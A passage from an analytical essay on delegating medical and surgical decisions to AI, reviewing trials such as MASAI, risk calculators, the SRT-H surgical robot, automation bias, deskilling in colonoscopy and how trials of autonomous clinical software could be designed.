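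All of these patients had the alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow ones, not care with and without the software. It also did not randomise patients. Clinicians may respond quickly when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and such patients might do better anyway. The researchers could adjust only for what the records contained. The alert may well save lives, but the 3.3-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how many.

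The best trial in which AI made a real decision about patients' care is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI randomised more than 105,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI, which gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

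The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Interval cancers are those that women discover between screening rounds, and screening may have missed them. The result met the trial's aim of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard screening, with the same proportion of false alarms. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

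The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those harms women by exposing them to unnecessary treatment. Even so, interval cancers are a much closer proxy for patients' health than agreement with a radiologist. The trial justifies letting AI decide only how many people should look at a mammogram, since a radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back.

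Automated insulin pumps choose doses, but their randomised trial measured glucose, not complications. The Nairobi trial of a language model counted deaths and hospital admissions, but clinical officers made every treatment decision. The other language-model studies described here used written cases, judged plans or tested conversations before an appointment. None of these language-model studies measured deaths or complications after a model had chosen a treatment by itself. A trial that did so may exist, but Bergamaschi and colleagues don't mention one in their November 2026 review of earlier work.

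### Agreement and benefit are different tests

Suppose that software and a doctor would make the same choice for 91 of 100 patients. Delegating the decision to the software would change treatment only for the other nine. It would help them if the software is right about all nine, and harm them if the doctor is. The agreement rate is 91% in both cases, the same as the rate at which Doctronic's reviewers approved its renewals in Utah.

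Doctors' preferences are not a reliable test of whether an AI's answer is correct. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed three doctors the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on 315 exam-style cases, with and without tools such as literature search. The doctors preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases, but they sometimes ranked its answer first when it was wrong, even though they could see its reasoning.

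Software's agreement with a guideline can be better evidence that patients will benefit than its agreement with a doctor. If trials have shown that a drug prevents strokes, software that prescribes it to the right patients will probably prevent strokes too. But some guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion because nobody has done the trials. Guidelines also usually cover one disease at a time, so an 80-year-old with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease might do badly if software followed all three guidelines perfectly. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge more generally that adherence is an imperfect proxy for quality.

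### How to test delegation

The most direct trial would randomise patients among three kinds of care: a doctor deciding alone, a doctor with AI advice, and AI deciding within set limits and escalating difficult cases. The second group matters because AI might do better than an unassisted doctor but worse than a doctor who uses it. Researchers should count every patient's outcome under the group the patient was assigned to, even if the AI escalates the case. Otherwise, passing the sickest patients to a doctor could make the AI's results look better than they are.

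Delegation doesn't always have to make patients healthier. If it saves doctors' time or shortens waits, it may be enough to show that patients do no worse, as MASAI did for interval cancers. The researchers first choose a margin δ, the largest increase in bad outcomes they would accept. If a proportion *p* of patients normally has a bad outcome, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

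patients. The constants give an equally good system an 80% chance of passing, and a system that is worse by exactly δ a 2.5% chance.

If 2% of patients normally have a treatment failure, as in Nairobi, and the researchers would accept no more than 2.5%, they need about 12,300 patients per group. If they study deaths instead, with a normal rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.15%, they need about 63,000 per group. Randomising clinicians instead of patients increases these numbers, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Choosing δ, the largest increase the researchers would accept, is also a value judgement about how many additional failures or deaths are acceptable to save doctors' time.

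A trial can need fewer patients if it randomises only those for whom a doctor and the software choose different treatments. Both choose a treatment for every patient, who gets that treatment if they agree. If they differ and both options are medically reasonable, the patient can agree to be assigned one at random. Suppose they disagree about 9% of patients, and following the software in those cases would cut complications from 10% to 5%. The researchers would need about 860 disputed cases, which they could find among roughly 9,600 patients. If they randomised everyone, and the other patients also had a 10% complication rate, they would need about 137,000 patients, because 91% would get the same treatment in either group.

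Unlike agreement rates, this design shows whether the doctor's or the software's judgement is better. But a doctor must consider every case, so the design doesn't test what happens when the doctor is absent. A doctor might notice that a patient is short of breath while discussing something else, and the software's results would then benefit from a safeguard that delegation removes. A system that does well on disputed cases should therefore still go through the three-group trial before it is used without a doctor.

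Some treatment decisions, such as how to adjust blood pressure drugs, are much easier to test than others. A trial could show within months whether software adjusts these drugs about as well as doctors do. It would need only around 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 3 mmHg in average blood pressure, given that patients typically vary by about 15 mmHg. Detecting rare harms such as kidney failure would still require monitoring many more patients after the trial. Adjusting blood pressure drugs would be a sensible treatment decision to try giving to a language model first.

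## Can surgical judgement be handed over?

A surgeon can't put back a section of bowel after removing it, whereas a doctor can change a badly chosen blood pressure tablet at the next appointment. An operation also involves several kinds of decision, and a hospital could delegate some but not others.

| Decision | Information | Time | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Scans, tests, an examination and a conversation with the patient | Usually weeks, but minutes in some emergencies | The surgeon can reconsider until the operation starts, though waiting has its own risks |
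| Which operation, and how to prepare | The same, plus detailed measurements of the anatomy | Usually days or weeks | The team can change the plan until the first incision |
| What to do as the operation unfolds | A direct view of the organs and constant readings from monitors | Seconds to minutes | A drug dose is easy to adjust, but a cut often can't be reversed |
| When to stop or change the plan | More about the anatomy than anyone knew beforehand, but no chance to ask the patient | Often minutes | The surgeon can sometimes close the wound and return another day |

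Researchers have concentrated on decisions made before surgery begins. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a systematic review, found 14 studies of software that supports decisions or predicts results, only two of which included any evaluation during an operation.

### Whether to operate

Risk calculators estimate a patient's chance of dying or having a complication after an operation. One of the best known belongs to the American College of Surgeons. A surgeon enters the planned operation and about 20 facts about the patient, such as age, diabetes and kidney failure. The original version used logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

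$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, each *x* is a fact about the patient, and each *b* is a weight estimated from past operations. Each fact has the same weight whatever else is wrong with the patient, unless the developers add extra terms.

POTTER, a calculator for emergency surgery, uses decision trees. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question. It might, for example, ask about kidney function only if the patient is elderly. Its developers used the records of about 400,000 emergency patients, according to *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*. Most older tools, including the College's, were based mainly on data from planned operations, as *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk)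 calculator* points out. A surgeon can trace the path to any of POTTER's estimates, but the trees have hundreds of branching points, so the path may not explain much.

Calculators usually predict somewhat better than surgeons do. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' estimates, covering 33,657 patients. Surgeons were good at ranking patients by their risk of death but usually overestimated the risk. In one study, four surgeons read 150 written emergency cases. About 17% of the patients had died. The surgeons' average estimate was more than twice that, while the estimate from POTTER, a risk calculator, was almost exactly right. POTTER also ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.84. The surgeons improved when they saw its estimates but still did worse than POTTER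 alone.

Written cases put surgeons at a disadvantage because they normally see how ill a patient looks. In a study of 216 real patients, surgeons had an AUC of 0.70 for predicting complications, compared with 0.83 for the College's calculator. Combining the two gave about 0.86, although with so few patients the improvement over the calculator could be due to chance. In all five studies that tried such combinations, adding the surgeon's estimate improved on the calculator alone, usually by a small amount. Surgeons apparently notice something useful that the calculator's inputs don't capture.

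Even a perfect estimate of surgical risk wouldn't settle whether to operate, because the decision also depends on what will happen without surgery. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated meeting at which cancer specialists discussed a real patient's records. Her colon tumour bled continually, so she needed repeated transfusions. A prediction model put her in the highest risk group, partly because of her anaemia and poor fitness, and many of the team began to doubt whether she should have surgery. Then one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of them changed their minds, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding that was making her so weak.

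The model correctly linked her anaemia to a higher risk of a bad result, but the anaemia was also the main reason to operate. A system that refused surgery to everyone above a set level of risk would turn away patients like her, who may have the most to gain.

### The patients missing from surgical records

A system that decides who should have surgery has to predict how surgery would go for patients whom surgeons would have turned down. Surgical records can't show this, because such patients weren't operated on.

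Suppose that 100 frail patients look identical in a hospital's records. Surgeons operate only on the 30 who can climb a flight of stairs, an ability nobody records, and two of them die. The other 70 don't have surgery, but 14 of them would have died if they had. A model trained on the operations estimates a 7% risk of death for anyone with this record. If the hospital used the model to approve surgery for everyone with an estimated risk below 10%, all 100 would have surgery and 16 would die.

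More records of operations wouldn't correct this error. If surgeons avoid very ill patients to protect their published death rates, even fewer of those patients appear in the records. Estimates of what happens without surgery have the same problem, because the patients left untreated are often the most ill, as with large aneurysms. This makes surgery look more beneficial than it is.

Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording every patient referred for surgery, including those whom surgeons turned down, with the reason. But the surest remedy is a randomised trial in patients for whom the right choice is uncertain. EVAR 2, a British trial published in 2005, randomly assigned 338 people with aneurysms who were too ill for open repair to either endovascular repair or no repair. Survival over the next four years did not differ significantly between the groups. About a quarter of the no-repair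 group had a repair anyway, which makes any benefit harder to detect. Even so, a system trained only on successful repairs in fitter patients would probably have predicted a clearer benefit.

### Choosing the operation and preparing the patient

Specialists can agree about a patient's risk and still recommend different treatments. In Bräuner and colleagues' simulations, teams at four Danish and Norwegian hospitals all put one patient with colon cancer in the same risk group as the model. Two teams recommended removing the right side of the colon, and two recommended immunotherapy. The hospitals saw the case in different formats, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a better estimate of risk wouldn't have resolved it.

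Language models can recommend a treatment directly. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) describes a study in which three models agreed with specialist teams on 62.5% to 65.4% of 1,423 colorectal cancer cases. In another study, of 30 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% once the researchers told the model whether surgeons could potentially remove the tumours. Deciding that requires much of the surgical judgement in such a case, so the higher figure mainly shows that the model could recommend a suitable treatment after a specialist had answered the hardest question.

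Preparation for surgery is easier to delegate. Before a bowel operation, a frail patient may benefit from exercise training, better nutrition and treatment for anaemia, but giving all of this to everyone would be expensive. A Danish study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 used each patient's predicted risk to decide how much of this care they received.

The researchers built their model, AID-SURG, from the records of 18,403 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They checked it on another 806 patients and then used it in the care of 194. The model predicted each patient's chance of dying within a year, and doctors used the result to assign one of four care packages:

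- Group A had a risk below 1%.
- Group B had a risk of 1% to 5%.
- Group C had a risk of 5% to 15%.
- Group D had a risk above 15% and received the most intensive care.

Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of patients who had this personalised care, against 28.0% of those who had standard care. Medical complications, such as pneumonia, fell from 37.3% to 23.7%. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports 35% fewer readmissions and possible savings of about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient. It credits the AI tool with these improvements.

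The study doesn't justify that conclusion, because it compared patients before and after the change instead of randomising them. Surgery or nursing may have improved for other reasons. The hospital also introduced the model and the care packages together, as Nikitaras and colleagues note, so the packages may have produced the whole benefit. A surgeon who assigned the same packages by judgement might have done just as well. With 194 patients, the true rate of severe complications under the new system could plausibly be between 14% and 25%.

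A one-year risk of death is also an imperfect guide to who needs preparation. A patient may be at high risk because of advanced cancer or old age, which exercise can't change, while someone at lower risk may have anaemia that doctors could easily treat. To assign the packages well, a system would need to estimate how much each patient would benefit from them.

An ongoing randomised trial should show what the model itself adds. *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, from Zealand University Hospital, plans to enrol 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals. An experienced surgeon judges each patient's risk, unaided in one group and with the model's help in the other. Both groups get the same four packages, so any benefit from the packages alone should appear in both. The model is not used to decide who is eligible for surgery.

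The researchers chose the size of the trial to detect a saving of about $95 per patient. They assume that unaided surgeons put too many patients in the high-risk groups, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that surgeons overestimate the risk of death. The trial could therefore succeed by sparing some patients weeks of preparation they don't need. But if about 20% of patients have a severe complication, 600 patients per group are too few to reliably detect an increase in that rate of less than about six and a half percentage points.

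### Controlling blood pressure during an operation

Anaesthetic drugs and blood loss often lower a patient's blood pressure during surgery, and prolonged low pressure is associated with kidney injury. The anaesthetist responds with fluids or vasopressors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records from one Florida hospital to learn a policy for choosing the doses.

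An AI policy trained on 34,186 operations and tested on 15,835 later ones chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every 15 minutes. Its reward is +15 if the patient avoids kidney injury in the three days after surgery and −15 otherwise, with 1.75 points subtracted whenever blood pressure is too low. On average, the policy recommended less of both treatments than doctors gave. It matched doctors' vasopressor doses 69% of the time and came close to their fluid doses 41% of the time.

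The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. Patients received little or no vasopressor in at least half of the 15-minute periods, so a program that never recommended the drug would also have matched doctors in many of those periods.

Patients whose treatment was close to the policy's recommendations had the fewest kidney injuries, but confounding could explain this. A patient who is bleeding heavily, for example, may get much larger doses than the policy recommends and have a kidney injury because of the bleeding. The policy also scored higher than doctors in off-policy evaluation, which confounding can also bias.

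The records omit much of what the anaesthetist knows. The policy uses information such as age, heart rate, depth of anaesthesia and the drugs given so far, but not blood loss, the type of operation or what the surgeon is doing. During an open aneurysm repair, the surgeon clamps the aorta, and blood pressure can fall sharply within a minute of the clamp's release. The surgeon warns the anaesthetist, who prepares for the fall. A policy that receives only average readings every 15 minutes can't prepare in the same way, and may recommend treatment for a fall that is already over.

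Adiyeke and colleagues say that their policy needs prospective testing. Controlling blood pressure is still a promising task to delegate because, as with insulin, a wrong dose shows up quickly and the next one can correct it. Adiyeke and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software warned anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure was about to fall. The warnings prompted them to act earlier and more often, and patients spent less time with low pressure. A cautious next trial could let software adjust a vasopressor within narrow limits and alert the anaesthetist if the pressure didn't respond. However, it would also have to count kidney injuries, since they appear days later.

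### A robot that clips and cuts

Surgeons use robots in almost a quarter of American operations and control the robots' every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere developed SRT-H, a system that moves its instruments without a surgeon at the controls. In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested it on part of a gallbladder removal.

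Before removing a gallbladder, surgeons must close and cut the duct and artery attached to it. SRT-H breaks this stage into 17 tasks, such as gripping the duct, placing a clip and cutting with scissors. It learned them by imitation, from captioned videos of surgeons operating on dead pigs, as Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* explains. One model uses the camera images to generate an instruction in ordinary words, either for the next task or to correct a mistake. A second model converts that instruction into movements. If the gripper misses the duct, the first model can generate an instruction to move the gripper and try again.

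SRT-H completed the stage on all eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon intervening. It took longer than a human surgeon, but Electronics360 reported that the results were comparable with an expert's. This is impressive, though after eight successes the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%. The gallbladders had also been removed from the animals, so they couldn't bleed or move with breathing.

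SRT-H can choose its next movement and recover from some errors, but people had already decided to remove the gallbladder and chosen the tasks for doing so. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told GDN Online that it was an advance towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures", though the experiment tested something narrower.

In 2017 the engineer Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale that helps separate these abilities. At level 0 a robot only copies the surgeon's movements, and at level 1 it guides or steadies them. At level 2 it carries out a task the surgeon has chosen, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 it proposes plans and carries out the one the surgeon selects. At level 4 it makes the decisions while a surgeon supervises, and at level 5 it needs no surgeon. SRT-H's developers claim "step-level autonomy", meaning it can complete one stage of an operation.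 On Yang's scale this is an advanced form of level 2, because the robot doesn't choose the operation's goal or propose a different one.

Laser eye surgery shows how far a surgeon's movements can be automated without handing over the surgeon's judgement. The laser reshapes the cornea faster and more precisely than any hand could, and the surgeon doesn't guide each pulse. Before the laser starts, the surgeon decides whether the patient is suitable and how much of the cornea to remove.

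Krieger's earlier robot, STAR, operated on living pigs. New Atlas calls STAR's 2022 keyhole surgery the first autonomous robot surgery on a live animal, although an earlier version had stitched pigs' bowels in open surgery in 2016. SRT-H's published test did not involve a living animal or a person. Some later research gives the robot a more modest role. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested whether a robot could follow the thread while a surgeon sews, which an assistant normally does. The surgeon can take the thread back if the robot makes a mistake.

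### Knowing when to stop

The most serious common danger in gallbladder surgery is cutting the wrong duct. The main bile duct runs close to the one the surgeon needs to cut, and inflammation can make them hard to tell apart. Surgeons are taught to clear away the surrounding tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. If they can't get this view, they may remove only part of the gallbladder, switch to open surgery or stop.

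A robot trained by imitation may learn little about when to stop an operation, because videos of completed operations contain few examples of surgeons giving up. Training SRT-H on dead pigs was a sensible way to teach clipping and cutting, but a surgeon has little reason to abandon an operation on a dead pig. To teach a system when to stop, developers would need recordings of difficult operations, including those in which surgeons changed course and those in which they should have but didn't.

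Software could still help here without controlling any instruments. A surgeon who has spent two hours on a difficult operation may be reluctant to abandon it, but the time already spent wouldn't influence a program that judges only the current image. A hospital might require the surgeon to pause before cutting a duct that the program can't identify. A false alarm would usually delay the operation by a minute or two. In an aneurysm repair, a required pause would be dangerous once the surgeon has clamped and opened the aorta, because the patient can't safely wait.

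### Surgeons' objections

Some surgeons argue that much of their judgement is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A surgeon may sense from the end of the bed that a patient is too weak for an operation, or from the feel of the bowel that stitches won't hold. If nobody records these impressions, an AI system can't learn from them.

The studies of risk prediction partly support this, since surgeons' estimates add something to the calculators'. But they also show that a system can use a surgeon's unexplained impression if the surgeon gives it as a number. Intuition can also be tested and improved. In one study that Yang and colleagues describe, surgeons received feedback on their predictions of complications, and their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90 on a second set of patients. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to include a surgeon's assessment in the decision, but a weaker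 reason to always give the surgeon the final say.

Unexpected anatomy is a more serious objection to autonomous surgery. An artery may take an unusual course, or scars from an old operation may have stuck the bowel to the abdominal wall. A robot could learn from more operations than any surgeon will ever see, including many with rare anatomy, but it would need enough examples of each variation and would have to recognise any it had not seen before. Handing over to a human is also harder in surgery than in a prescription service. If the robot cuts an artery, a surgeon has to take over within seconds, so she must already be in the room, know what has happened and still have the skill to repair the artery.

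The third objection concerns responsibility for the patient on the table. The surgeons Bräuner and colleagues interviewed wanted to remain free to overrule the model, and one worried that high predicted risks would lead to "surgical undertreatment". A surgeon who has met the patient and promised to look after her may persist with a difficult repair, or stop one that is going badly, because he feels answerable to her.

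This commitment is valuable, but it doesn't make surgeons consistent. One interviewee said the decision about a patient could be completely different depending on who attended the meeting. Surgeons in the study mostly welcomed the model because they expected it to reduce such differences. However, those who volunteered were probably more enthusiastic than most, and one of the researchers owns shares in the company that sells the software. A surgeon can also take responsibility for an operation without making every movement, as eye surgeons do with lasers, but it is much harder to take responsibility for a change of plan that a machine makes before the surgeon has had time to judge it.

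### Consent to a change of plan

Before an operation, a patient agrees to a particular procedure and often to some alternatives. A man having keyhole surgery may agree that the surgeon can switch to an open operation if necessary. Surgeons can't list every procedure that might be needed, so the National Health Service's standard consent form in Britain also allows unlisted ones, but only if they are necessary to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm.

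If a machine could change the plan during surgery, a patient's consent to "whatever gives the best expected outcome" would be too vague. She wouldn't know which outcomes the system counted or how it weighed them, and she couldn't object under anaesthetic. Her consent would be more meaningful if she agreed to a short list of changes and the circumstances that would trigger each one.

Suppose that a surgeon removes a tumour from a woman's bowel and can then either join the two ends or create a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen that empties into a bag. The join may leak, which can be fatal, while the stoma will affect the rest of her life. If a leak would be *L* units of harm to her and a stoma would be *S*, and other differences are small, the stoma is better when the probability of a leak, *p*, satisfies

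$$p > \frac{S}{L}$$

If a patient considers a leak five times as bad as a stoma, she should prefer the stoma once the risk of a leak exceeds 20%. Someone who considers it only twice as bad should accept a risk of up to 50%. The surgeon could discuss this with each patient beforehand, and the system could then apply that patient's threshold instead of an average one.

This could respect her wishes better than current practice, in which a surgeon may have to guess them during the operation. But few people can say exactly how much worse a leak would be, and her answer might depend on how the surgeon described life with a stoma. The system's estimate of the risk could also be wrong. For a change as lasting as a stoma, a surgeon should confirm the estimate and the choice before the system acts on them.

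No list will cover everything that might be found during surgery. If the robot's camera shows a suspicious growth on an ovary during bowel surgery, removing it might prevent a second operation but could also end the woman's chance of having children. Her consent to bowel surgery doesn't cover that choice, however good the expected outcome. Unless delay would put her in serious danger, the surgeon should finish the agreed operation and ask her when she wakes up.

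## Can a doctor supervise the system effectively?

A supervising doctor has to catch the system's errors without overriding its correct advice. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, two of them wrong. The doctor who reviews them catches one of the errors but also overrides three of the 98 correct recommendations. Four patients then get the wrong treatment, compared with two if she had not reviewed the recommendations.

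More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. After review, the share of patients who get the wrong treatment is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review therefore reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 2% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. When 20% are wrong, she must be more than four times as likely. A doctor can improve a poor system fairly easily, but with a good one she has few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. Staying alert is also harder when errors are rare. A doctor who reviews 50 renewals a day will see an error about once a day if the rate is 2%, but only once in 20 working days if it is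 0.1%.

This arithmetic treats every mistake as equally serious, which is often wrong. If the error she catches is a fatal dose and the three needless overrides each delay a prescription by a day, her review is well worthwhile. But a reviewer who expects blame for a missed error and none for a needless override has a reason to override too often. The assumption that she catches half the errors may also be optimistic. In the study of 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians at least partly followed harmful AI advice more than half the time.

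### Advice on difficult sepsis cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors respond to advice that is often poor. Their software finds the 100 moments in past sepsis patients' care that most resemble the current patient's situation, groups them by the fluids and vasopressors given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. In off-policy evaluation, its recommendations scored higher overall than the care doctors actually gave. The advantage shrank significantly, and may have disappeared, for the patients doctors are most likely to want help with, namely those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those with very different plausible treatments.

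The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors four to six difficult written cases each, based on real patients. For each case, the doctor chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three kinds of advice and withheld that advice for one of the doctor's cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option, and the main measure was how often doctors chose a top-rated one.

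| What the doctor saw | Top-rated choices | Top-rated choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation made much better choices than the software did. They also chose significantly better than doctors who were shown which options to avoid. But no kind of advice led to significantly better decisions than having no advice.

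When the software gave a single recommendation, doctors chose exactly what it recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. This suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

Poor advice also seemed to move some doctors towards treatments that the software hadn't mentioned. The options formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A doctor who chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation might have given the recommended litre of fluid but added a vasopressor. The share of such choices rose from 26% to 39% when the advice was poor and fell from 49% to 21% when it was good. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the rise and the fall almost certainly isn't. When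 the advice was poor, these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to have the top rating than more distant ones.

Some doctors said the advice made them reconsider the patient. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Warnings were less useful, because when the software warned against good treatments, the share of doctors choosing them fell from 16% to 4%.

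These results are more encouraging for using AI as decision support than for having a doctor approve decisions an autonomous system has already made. Every doctor in the study had to choose a treatment, whereas a reviewer can click "approve" without working out what she would have done. The cases were also deliberately hard, so the software made plenty of mistakes for the doctors to correct. The experts' ratings are only a proxy for patient survival.

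### When a language model is wrong

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias with a language model. The trial gave six fictitious cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and let them consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, about 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

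The course therefore didn't make doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The trial also compared bad advice only with good advice, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better without the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar problem in mammography, where readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The review concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

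Doctors also ignore correct advice, as some evidently did in the GPT-4 trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Training that only makes doctors more suspicious could reduce automation bias and still leave patients worse off, because the doctors would also reject more correct advice. Tests of a training course should therefore include both correct and incorrect recommendations.

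### Losing the skill to supervise

A reviewer needs to know how to do the task herself, and she may lose that skill if software does it for her. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and after the tool arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a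 fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational comparison of two periods, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89), but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had a colonoscopy without AI. If higher-risk patients tended to get the AI tool, detection without it would fall even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed.

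Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may just have searched less carefully on days when the tool was off, without losing any skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations because it reports a Norwegian trial that took the tool away completely. The trial measured how often thirteen doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

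| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly from the first period to the last. This suggests any decline in Poland might have been temporary, but it doesn't rule out a lasting one. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), and the low end of that range corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%. The doctors also went through the periods in the same order, so improvement with practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

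Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The risk is probably greater for a doctor who only approves an autonomous system's decisions, because she would not get the practice that the Polish doctors still got from examining every patient themselves.

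### Testing the effects of repeated exposure

A 20-minute experiment can't show how a doctor will use the software after a year. By then she may have learned when to trust it, stopped checking it or grown tired of its warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

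They separate the effects of assistance by comparing doctors with different histories of using it. Suppose that after six months, doctors would make the right decision at these rates:

| Previous six months | Today | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 80% |
| No AI | AI | 88% |
| AI | AI | 84% |
| AI | No AI | 76% |

The immediate effect of AI is a gain of 8 points (88 − 80). The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the AI, is a loss of 4 (84 − 88), so the overall effect is a gain of 4. Doctors who lose access to the AI do 4 points worse than those who never had it (76 − 80), a difference Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect.

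Many trials randomise each decision, so the same doctor sees advice for one patient and not for the next. In this example, if a trial gave experienced users advice on most cases, they would score roughly 84% with advice and 76% without it. The measured gain would be about 8 points, twice the true benefit, because using the AI had made the doctors worse at deciding without it. The sepsis study has a mild form of this problem, since its "unaided" doctors had often just seen the software's advice on other cases.

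Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising doctors to four schedules: always using the software, never using it, starting at different times, or stopping at different times. This design can estimate all the effects, but it needs more doctors than a trial that only compares "always" with "never". It also assumes that the software stays the same, so monthly updates would make the results hard to interpret.

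### What should a doctor do when the software disagrees?

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather give none and monitor the patient closely, and guidelines don't settle which option is better.

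Some philosophers think the doctor should defer to the system. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that if the system reaches better medical verdicts than doctors do, a doctor who takes the evidence seriously will adopt its verdict, although they worry about how this affects patient-centred care. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens think deferring is reasonable when an algorithm has learned from the opinions of several experts.

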